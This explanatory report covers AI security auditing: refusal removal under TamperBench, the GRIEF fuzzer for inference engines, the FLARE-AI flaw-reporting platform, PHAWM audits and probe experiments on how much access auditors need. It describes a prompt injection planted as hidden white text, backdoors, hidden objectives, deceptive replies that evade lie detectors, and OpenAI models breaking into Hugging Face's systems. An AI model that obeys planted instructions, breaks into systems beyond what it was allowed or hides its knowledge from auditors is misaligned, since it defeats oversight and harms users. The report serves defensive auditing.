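The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) warns that people could use altered models for mass disinformation, email scams and instructions for making hazardous chemicals. TamperBench shows that a model's refusals can be removed, but not how much real help the model would then give, because the harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, whether or not the instructions would work. Most of the models tested were also small, and removing refusals would matter more for the most capable open-weight models.

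### GRIEF: fuzzing the software that serves models

vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source inference engines, the programs that run models. To save time and money, they process many users' requests together and keep intermediate results in a shared memory, the KV cache, for reuse. A mistake in this bookkeeping can let one user's request disturb another's.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, present GRIEF, which searches for such mistakes. It began as a project in an advanced university course, according to Brachfeld (2026), in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*. GRIEF is a fuzzer, like the Google service that supplied CyberGym's flaws: it varies inputs automatically and watches for failures. A conventional fuzzer might send a video player thousands of damaged files. GRIEF instead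 varies a timetable of requests, each of which is perfectly valid:

1. It starts with a timetable that fixes when each request arrives, how long it is and whether the user cancels it.
2. It changes the timetable by moving requests, adding or cancelling some, or joining parts of two timetables together.
3. It runs the new timetable against a live server and records errors, delays and memory use. Timetables that put the server under unusual strain become the starting point for further changes.
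4. It replays suspicious timetables under controlled conditions to see whether the problem is real.

The last step is needed because a model can answer the same question differently for harmless reasons. GRIEF finds the first word, or part of a word, at which the original answer and the replay differ. It then compares the probabilities the model assigned to the two options during the replay. If these were 41% and 40%, a tiny rounding difference could have changed which option the model chose, so GRIEF dismisses the case. If the gap is large, GRIEF treats the difference as a fault in the engine.

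The team ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine. The paper, from May 2026, reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, and by July the total was 16, according to Brachfeld. They fall into three groups, and Zhao and colleagues studied one example of each:

- **Wrong answers.** A model answered a sum about baby clothes correctly, with 87, when its request ran alone. When a particular kind of request ran alongside, it answered 63 in all ten trials, in fluent prose and with no error message.
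- **Starvation.** Eight users normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first word of a reply. One attacker then sent a single type of valid request over and over for 47 minutes. In that time only 16 of the other users' requests received a first word, typically after about 19 seconds. In the period before the attack, 3,618 requests had completed.
- **Crashes.** GRIEF found a way to crash SGLang after about two minutes. The timetable has 53 events, and the server handles each type of strain in it without trouble when it occurs alone.

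A test that sends one request at a time would miss all three. GRIEF can also miss flaws, so a run without alarms does not prove that an engine has none. The team ran it on two engines, mostly with one very small model on a single processor, and tested only servers it controlled. Commercial services may limit how often customers can send requests or keep customers apart, so the same attacks might do less harm there.

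### What the maintainers did

The engines' maintainers confirmed 10 of the flaws, and four received CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Neither step guarantees a repair. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an SGLang crash that matches GRIEF's in version, component and type of error. In late July, a proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance.

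The original report of the flaw behind the wrong answers, VulDB's *Submit #801297*, said that vLLM passed memory from one user's request to the next without clearing it, so one person's conversation could influence another's reply or even appear in it. VulDB, a vulnerability database, assigned the flaw a CVE number in April 2026. In early May, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) advised users to install a patch, but by late August GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, listed the flaw as disputed.

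GCVE's entry and OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) both state that the proposed patch did not work, and both quote an outsider's innocent explanation. vLLM groups requests by arrival time, and different groupings change the order of its arithmetic, causing rounding differences that can change a reply. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* confirms that both engines' answers can vary even when the user has turned randomness off.

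The experiments give mixed evidence on whether rounding caused the wrong answers. The answers stayed the same beside an ordinary request and changed consistently beside the attacker's, and GRIEF's check for near-ties is meant to screen out rounding. But the wrong answer was identical whatever text the attacker's request contained. This is evidence against a leak of one user's words to another, and it is what one would expect if only the size and timing of the neighbouring request mattered. vLLM has a setting that makes its results independent of how requests are grouped. If the wrong answers persisted with that setting on, rounding differences from grouping would be a less plausible explanation.

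Brachfeld reports that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another's session, which would be far more serious. The published experiment on this flaw found no such leak. This dispute does not affect the findings about the slowdown and the crash. The figure of 16 is best read as a count of reported flaws, of which 10 are confirmed and at least one of those catalogued is contested.

### Why a pass at one layer says little about the others

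The three tools assume attackers with different powers, so a pass rules out different things.

| Tool | What the attacker has | What a pass means | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVISE | The ability to send messages | The model gave no harmful help in 25 conversations | Someone with a copy of the model trains the refusals away |
| TamperBench | A copy of the weights | The refusals survived nine kinds of tampering | A clever conversation gets round the refusals without any tampering |
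| GRIEF | Ordinary access to a shared server | The engine kept requests apart in the timetables tried | The engine faithfully delivers a harmful answer |

Llama 3.3 70B gave no harmful help under AVISE's fixed script. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an earlier model from the same family, scored 0.93 for harmfulness after tampering changed the weights that produce its refusals. The two results are compatible because AVISE's script tests refusals as the developer left them.

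The sum about baby clothes illustrates the same point about the engine. The model's weights were identical when it answered 87 and when it answered 63. AVISE would not have detected the fault, because it runs its conversations without other users' traffic. Someone who saw the wrong answer would probably have blamed the model. Brachfeld notes that users often mistake such faults for hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. A faulty engine could also distort a test of the model, since TamperBench can run its models on vLLM.

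An auditor therefore has to start with how people will use the system. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server for one clerk at a time faces little risk from other users' requests, but it should repeat the jailbreak test after any further training. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet cannot alter the weights, but its requests may run on the same engine as those of other customers, and only the provider can run GRIEF on that engine or allow someone else to do so.

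## Platforms for reporting flaws and for audits by non-specialists

The University of Oulu's jailbreak test got harmful help from all nine models tested, which came from four developers. A user who came across the same trick would probably tell one developer at most, and the others would not learn of it. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a website where someone can report a flaw once and send the report to every organisation concerned. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern University, Harvard and Hugging Face led its development. PHAWM, a project led by the University of Glasgow, helps people without technical training to audit AI systems themselves.

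### One flaw, many systems

Many companies build products on the same model, so a weakness in that model can reappear in dozens of products. An attack on one model also often works on its competitors. As Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms could take a day or more. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on social media instead, where attackers can also read them.

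The plan for a shared reporting system grew out of the October 2024 workshop at which Lauren McIlvenny and Rumman Chowdhury spoke. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors, recommended that outsiders file standardised flaw reports and that developers set up programmes to receive them. It also recommended that developers offer safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, and proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to get reports of widely shared flaws to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* mentioned plans for a prototype website and a pilot of the centre. FLARE-AI is that website, and it leaves much of the centre's intended work to existing security organisations.

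Members of the group had also tried out formal flaw reports at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Testers received a description of what the model was meant to do and had to support their reports with statistics. An independent panel settled disputes about whether a reported flaw was real. FLARE-AI has no such panel, so each recipient of a report decides for itself.

### Twelve reporting systems and five problems

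Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which has two. The others include public databases of AI incidents, security organisations, and a proposed international format from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and identified five problems:

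- The channels are hard to find and their rules are unclear. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine allow publication, and eight coordinate with other organisations.
- The systems accept different things. Some take only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already happened. Google distinguishes four kinds of attack through prompts, but its reward programme covers only three. The systems also classify harms differently, which makes reports hard to transfer.
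- The forms often omit details that developers need. Most ask only for the model's name, although a developer also needs the version and whether the person used it through a website, another company's product or a direct software connection. Only two forms ask whether the flaw is already public.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.
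- There is little guidance on material that is illegal to possess. Only one of the 12 forms, that of the AI Incident Database, provides it.

The third problem is hard to solve because reporters told the team that long forms would discourage them, while developers asked for more detail. Existing forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (a form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that tracks security problems). FLARE-AI requires only a few answers and shows further questions when they are relevant.

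### A harmless flaw in eight steps

Suppose a librarian asks an AI assistant to summarise a document, and the summary ends with an irrelevant remark about penguins. The document contains an instruction for AI systems to mention penguins, written in white text on a white background. The librarian tries assistants from two other companies, and both also mention penguins.

Step 1 of the form consists of three yes-or-no questions:

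- Has the flaw already caused harm? No.
- Could someone with bad intentions use it? Yes, because a hidden line could also tell an assistant to leave out a safety warning.
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? No.

The first two answers sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The librarian's report is classed as a vulnerability because an attacker could use the flaw but nobody has been harmed. The answers also determine which questions appear later. For example, someone who reports a fault that no attacker could use does not see the questions about attackers.

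In step 2, the librarian names the three assistants and can add contact details. Anyone who does not know which version they used can choose "unknown".

The next steps cover the flaw itself. The librarian selects the types of impact before writing the description, because the designers found that the categories help people describe a problem. There are separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, which academics suggested because a fault such as excessive flattery may look minor in one conversation but be serious across a whole population. The librarian can also attach the document, explain how to reproduce the flaw, check it against the companies' policies, and state any plans to publish.

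Longpre and colleagues list six core required fields. The librarian might complete them like this:

| Required field | The librarian's entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter identifier | An email address |
| System | The three assistants, with their versions |
| Type of flaw | Vulnerability: the assistant obeys instructions hidden in a document |
| Description | White text in a document makes the assistant mention penguins in its summary |
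| Impact | Reputational: readers may stop trusting the library's summaries |
| Time | The date and time of the report |

The identifier need not reveal who the reporter is, since FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports. The longest version of the form has 30 fields.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a JSON-LD file, which both people and computers can read. This format labels each piece of information and can link it to other data. For instance, an assistant's name appears under a label for the affected system, with a link to its developer's website. A recipient's software can therefore find all reports about one product without anyone reading them first. Programs can also convert the file to the formats that different organisations use.

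In step 8, the librarian downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests the three developers and any relevant security organisations and databases. The librarian can change the selection, or choose no recipients and handle the report privately.

Security researchers tested early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They ran into confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team corrected. These sessions could not show whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

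### Illegal material

Someone who finds that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime by saving an example as evidence or sending it to the developer. FLARE-AI asks reporters about such material, and if they answer yes, it blocks the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Child safety experts persuaded the team to also show this guidance when someone later selects a related category, such as harm to children, because people classify the same problem differently.

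Blocking these reports keeps illegal images out of the system, but it also prevents FLARE-AI from alerting the developer. Some of the experts had suggested two separate reports to avoid this. One, containing the evidence, would go to an authority such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and the other would go to FLARE-AI and identify only the model involved.

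### What worked at launch

FLARE-AI opened to the public on July 1, 2026. People could complete the form, download a report, and consult a directory of 15 existing reporting systems. Automatic delivery was much more limited than in the paper, which describes a choice of dozens of organisations. Zhu and colleagues called the website a demo and said that reports reached only the few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the rest, the website listed suitable recipients, and the reporter had to contact them.

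FLARE-AI has a working connection to the CERT Coordination Center, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The FLARE-AI team does not appear to have announced any further connections by early December 2026. Until the major developers are connected, reporters can use FLARE-AI to avoid writing a dozen separate reports, but they still have to do some of the sending themselves.

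### What the CERT Coordination Center does with a report

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, specialises in coordinated disclosure: telling the affected developers about a flaw and giving them time to fix it before it becomes public. The security field has worked this way for about three decades. A software engineer at the institute connected FLARE-AI to VINCE, the online system through which CERT/CC receives reports.

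The librarian's report would go through the following stages:

1. Specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team, AISIRT, review the report and decide whether it needs action.
2. If it does, they contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. They can also look for the same weakness in products the librarian never tried.
3. They can assign the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier that four of GRIEF's flaws received.
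4. They can publish a vulnerability note, which tells the makers and users of affected products about the flaw.

The second stage adds the most to what the librarian could do alone. McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT and advised the FLARE-AI team, points out that someone who finds a problem in one product isn't checking whether other companies' products share it. CERT/CC has the staff and contacts to check.

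These procedures suit some AI flaws better than others. A given input either crashes a program or doesn't, but an assistant might follow the hidden line in seven attempts out of ten, and the people involved would have to agree on what rate counts as a flaw. Companies can also change an online model without telling its users, and CERT/CC may then be unable to reproduce what the librarian saw. Instructions hidden in documents are a recognised security problem, but FLARE-AI's scope also includes flaws such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, which fit poorly into a catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

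### Whether reports help attackers

A description of an unrepaired flaw is useful to criminals, so a system that gathers many of them is an attractive target. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and that reporters control who receives them. They also describe access rules under which developers would get the full technical details and incident databases would get only the information suitable for the public.

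This resolves the worry about one large store of secrets, but only for the current design. Longpre and colleagues also describe connections that would let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk, which would require somebody to store the reports. Sending reports to more recipients also creates more places from which they could leak.

The risk also depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw. The company behind an online assistant can fix a flaw for all users at once, so delaying publication protects people. But a published attack on an open-weight model may work indefinitely on copies people have already downloaded.

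Secrecy also has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure made companies release fixes for ordinary software much faster. Many jailbreaks already appear on social media without warning to developers, so a system for notifying developers first would reduce the help attackers get, if people used it.

Useless reports may be a more immediate problem. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Chowdhury says FLARE-AI could be useful to developers, but worries that recipients may face a flood of reports, many of them trivial, and says reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them. Security researchers who advised the team also expected a flood, because the same jailbreak can be submitted in hundreds of slightly different wordings. They recommended software that recognises reports with similar meanings.

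A law could give such a scheme the authority that Chowdhury has in mind. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill that three representatives introduced in the U.S. Congress. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop a programme for voluntary flaw reports. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) includes a national database, which NIST or an organisation it designates could run. The EU's AI Act makes some incident reports compulsory, but FLARE-AI does not prepare reports in the form that regulators require.

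### PHAWM: audits by the people an AI system affects

FLARE-AI depends on somebody noticing a flaw. PHAWM, which stands for Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies, brings people together to look for problems. In February 2026 it released a free, open-source online tool, the Workbench, with a guide to running an audit, the Methodology. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages. A hospital might use them to examine an AI system that decides which patients get a reminder call before an appointment:

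1. The person who starts the audit, called the instigator, describes the system in everyday language. Here this could be a hospital manager.
2. The instigator invites people who use the system or whom its decisions affect, such as receptionists and patients.
3. The participants identify good and bad effects that matter in their own lives or work, choose ways to measure them, and judge the system against their own criteria. A deaf patient might require that the system always offers a text message instead of a call. Each participant's criteria lead to a pass or a fail.
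4. The instigator collects the results and can use them to draw up a plan of action.

An organisation can audit a system it has built or one it is thinking of buying. The instigator then works for the developer or the customer, so the audit is third-party only if an outside group starts it. The hospital also decides whom to invite and what to do about a fail. *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, 2025) gives three purposes for an audit: finding harms and risks, checking that a model behaves as expected, and establishing trust. PHAWM is best suited to the first. A hospital can learn what worries its patients from a set of personal verdicts, but an outsider would need to know who took part and how they measured the effects before relying on a pass.

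PHAWM has £3.5 million from Responsible AI UK, a research programme that distributes public money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The project involves more than 30 researchers from seven British universities and 28 partner organisations, including Public Health Scotland, the National Library of Scotland and Wikimedia. It ends in March 2028, according to Responsible AI UK. The team is developing training and support for certification, which might help the tool outlast the grant.

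### What non-specialists find

The PHAWM team held workshops in which 17 people without AI expertise, including patient representatives, teachers and parents, examined two real applications. SPARRA predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment in the coming year. The School Attachment Monitor, a prototype, analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their carers. The team presented the results at a conference in April 2026.

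According to *Empowering non-experts to create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education, the participants easily identified potential problems, including some the developers did not seem to have considered. They found it much harder to decide how to measure the problems, although step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures helped. They also wanted a third option besides pass and fail for effects that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The University of Glasgow's description of the released tool mentions only pass and fail.

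This evidence is encouraging but limited. The article describes potential problems but does not report that anyone confirmed them in the running systems or compared the participants' findings with those of specialists. Seventeen participants are enough to show where people get stuck in an audit, which was the main purpose of the workshops, but too few to establish how many real faults such groups find or miss.

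*Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) cites research that found ordinary users discover subtle failures that experts overlook, especially failures that arise only in particular circumstances. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a platform, similar to PHAWM's, that helps users compare images from AI generators, discuss what they see and write reports. Its designers first interviewed 11 users and seven industry practitioners. In later studies, practitioners considered the users' reports specific enough to act on. Like PHAWM, this work mostly concerns bias and social harm.

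### How far PHAWM covers security

PHAWM's public descriptions focus on bias, inaccuracy and unfair decisions. It was not built for security audits, and none of its four stages involves an attack on the system. A participant could still raise a security concern. For example, a patient might insist that the reminder system never reveal one person's appointments to another.

Checking that requirement takes different skills from checking whether the system offers text messages. The patient can see whether a text message arrives, but a privacy flaw may appear only when someone sends the system a carefully designed request. If nobody in the group knows how to write one, the system could pass the patient's test and still leak appointments to an attacker who does. The hospital could use a PHAWM audit to learn which failures its patients fear most, and then hire a security specialist to try to cause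 them.

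## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

A security specialist the hospital hires to attack its reminder system will want to see as much of the system as possible, but the company that sells it will want to show very little. Auditors and developers of the most advanced models have the same disagreement. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to settle part of it with experiments measuring how much an auditor gains from seeing more of a model, asking it more questions and having more computing power.

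### What auditors ask for and what companies fear

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from September 18, 2026, published after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Rumman Chowdhury. They ask for five things:

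- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff one-on-one. Companies may withhold sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.
- Evaluators should be independent. The company must not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on what they find.
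- Companies should bring in several evaluation groups with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies may redact only for a limited set of reasons, such as security and customers' privacy, and within a time limit.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.

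The signatories want this to complement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk. The letter's minimum conditions rule out some financial ties to AI companies but do not address evaluators that share the same donors.

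The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise, "where appropriate". But deeper access carries risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can work out details of the model's size and design. Leaked knowledge of how a company's safety filters work would help criminals. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

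Some of these risks exist without any special access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only black-box access extracted training data from models or used a model's answers to train an imitation. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risk. For example, a company can keep the weights on its own servers while auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface, or give auditors temporary accounts. Secure hardware can add protection.

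Outsiders often get little access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Governments may also be denied access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give the UK AI Security Institute their new models to test.

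### Replacing the auditor with a small neural network

Nobody can easily run the same human audit hundreds of times with different amounts of access. Goyal and colleagues therefore replaced the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do one audit task. They varied three resources:

- Access is how much of the model's working the probe receives. A model turns an input into an answer through a series of intermediate calculations, called hidden layers. The lowest level of access is the answer alone. The next adds the model's numerical confidence in it, and further levels add hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the answer.
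- Data is the number of queries, or questions put to the model.
- Compute is the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters (adjustable values).

The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers chose an audit task for which they knew the right answers, such as telling lies from honest replies.
2. They picked one combination of resources, for instance the reply text only, 100 replies and a probe with 2,000 parameters.
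3. They trained a probe with those resources and scored it on examples it had not seen.
4. They repeated this for every combination, 64 times each, with different random choices in the data and the training.
5. They drew lines connecting the combinations that scored equally well, like the contour lines that connect points of equal height on a map.

If one of these lines connects a probe with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries without losing accuracy. If no such line exists, the auditor needs the access. The scores are minimums, since a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources.

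### Fairness gaps: more queries help, access hardly does

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from the other. The gap is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know this sends n test applications, half from each group, and compares the approval rates. The standard error of the difference is

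√(0.6 × 0.4 / (n/2) + 0.4 × 0.6 / (n/2)) = √(0.96 / n)

| Queries | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 4 | 49 |
| 10 | 31 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 400 | 5 |
| 9,600 | 1 |

Quadrupling the number of queries halves the error, but with 100 queries the error is still half the size of the gap. Small samples can also make a fair model look unfair, because the gap is an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as a positive gap. If the bank approved 50% of both groups, an auditor with 100 queries would on average measure a gap of about 8 percentage points.

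Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, on artificial data. Each takes five numbers as input, one of which marks the group. During training, they rewarded or penalised the gap to different degrees, so some classifiers were much fairer than others. They trained the probes on 1,155 of the classifiers and used 253 for the final test. Each probe had to estimate a classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries and the classifier's responses.

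For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Extra queries helped less than in the bank example, presumably because a probe trained on 1,155 other classifiers can produce a fair estimate from four answers.

Access adds little here because an auditor can measure the gap from the model's answers alone. However, "access" in this study means seeing the calculations behind each answer, not having a copy of the model's weights. An auditor with a copy could run all 9,600 applications through the bank's model without asking for permission. The experiment therefore does not show that a copy would be of little use to a fairness auditor.

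### Manipulated answers: no number of queries replaces access

The second task was to detect whether the bank, knowing that it is being audited, is swapping applications. In this scenario, whenever the auditor submits an application that the model would reject, the bank secretly runs a similar one that the model approves and returns that answer instead.

The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and discarded any that had learned too little. To produce a manipulated answer, they chose a substitute input that was close to the original but for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe received the original query and the reported response, and predicted whether the two belonged together. At higher access levels, it also received the hidden-layer activations computed from the substitute.

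The score for this task, called AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the model's confidence raised the average score by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer closest to the answer raised it by another 0.06. Adding the middle layer made almost no difference, but adding the layer closest to the input raised the score by 0.05, probably because that layer retains information about the input that later layers lose. With all of this access, probes still averaged only about 0.69, including those limited to one query per classifier. More queries helped up to about 100, but larger probes rarely did better.

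How much access an auditor needs also depends on how careful the cheat is. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers replaced the input with the nearest one that received the opposite prediction. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases, so the model's confidence was low, and probes could use this to detect the swap almost perfectly without any hidden layers. A real auditor would not know which kind of cheat to expect. Once the product is on sale, but not before, the auditor could also send the same queries from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers.

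### Lies: one hidden layer makes most of the difference

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Their replies came from an existing collection, Liars' Bench. For example, a user asks whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answers correctly.

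The probe received the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions. Each model had about 450 statements and 5,000 to 5,400 transcripts, and no statement appeared in both training and testing. The table shows average AUROC scores across the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
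| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer closest to the answer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A probe given access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Once a probe has the first hidden layer, more transcripts can make up for fewer layers. Probes with all six layers scored 0.98 with 560 transcripts, and probes with one layer reached the same score with 3,000. A company that wanted to withhold the five deeper layers could in principle give the auditor about 2,400 more transcripts instead.

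The models differ in ways the averages don't show. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.88) did better than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.85), but for Qwen they did much worse (0.88 against 0.98). An access rule based on one model may therefore require too much or too little access for another.

The probes were also much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the transcripts, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new ones. In one of the new settings, a user with openly harmful aims asks a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking, and the model gives a different answer from its usual one. The probes scored 0.74 on Qwen in this setting, but 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. On Llama and Mistral, probes that used hidden layers did worse here than probes that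 used only word probabilities. More transcripts also tended to lower scores on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra information made the probes fit the lies in their training data too closely.

This is a problem for security auditors, who especially want to detect models that conceal dangerous knowledge. Even an auditor with deep access and an excellent score on known lies could miss that concealment.

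### A hidden objective that one team missed

In an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, teams of people competed to discover an objective hidden in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only send queries through an API, the ordinary software connection to a model, did not.

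The game is closer to a real audit than the probe experiments, because the investigators could choose what to try. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so we cannot tell which of the two it needed. Teams also differ in skill and luck. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found a smaller benefit when they compared automated lie detectors. Detectors that used a model's internal calculations performed only slightly better than those that read its text.

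### How far the results apply to security audits

None of the three tasks in the probe study was an attack, and the classifiers were very small. The language models were real, but they lied mostly because they were instructed to. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, which the auditor of a new model would not have. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers in a controlled setting and acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits.

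The probes also received a fixed set of queries, whereas a red team reads each reply and adjusts its next attempt, as AVISE's attacker model does. An attacker may need only one success, so an average score is a poor guide to the worst case. The study also left out the kinds of access that help attackers most. For example, an auditor who could only read a model's hidden layers could not repeat most of TamperBench's tests, which train the model further.

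The results are still a useful guide to what different security questions require. Measuring how often a known jailbreak works is like measuring a fairness gap, because the evidence is in the model's replies. An auditor who finds AVISE's 25 conversations too few can run more. Checking that a company's answers come from the product it sells is more like the manipulation task, in which probes limited to the final answer revealed nothing. An auditor who wants to know whether a thief could train away a model's refusals needs either the weights or permission to train the model.

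### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for what outside evaluators receive when they test a model for dangerous abilities. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time, and combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access before release, including versions without safety training or filters, and the model's written reasoning | Training on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; the safety filters' responses | All internal calculations; free choice of training method; direct tests of the filters |
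| Information | Topics covered in training; the model's standing instructions; brief statements about the company's own tests; how the filters work | Settings used in the product; a detailed description of the company's test methods | Full test reports; the make-up of the training data; rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
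| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, though they acknowledge that the code can be read differently. The code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025.

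Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. When they published the proposal in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The employee-like access that METR began to receive at Anthropic in October may go further than anything they surveyed. Charnock and colleagues classify training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count further training as white-box access, so a company that offers "grey-box access" should say which definition it is using.

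The two groups seem to disagree about whether one resource can replace another. Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can be interchangeable, and hope that this gives auditors and companies room to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, evaluators with black-box access may be unable to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, even if they have all the training data. But they accept that deeper access can partly compensate for a short evaluation, because seeing a model's word probabilities gives more precise results from fewer samples.

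The experiments support each side on different tasks. Extra queries are a good substitute for access when the model's answers contain the information the auditor wants, as with the fairness gap, but useless when they don't, as with the yes-or-no answers in the manipulation task. An auditor negotiating with a company should therefore decide what the audit is meant to find before trading access for more queries.

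### Computing power

None of the three access levels specifies how many queries evaluators may send or who provides the computing power, and the open letter does not mention computing power either. Goyal and colleagues argue that audit rules should set access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

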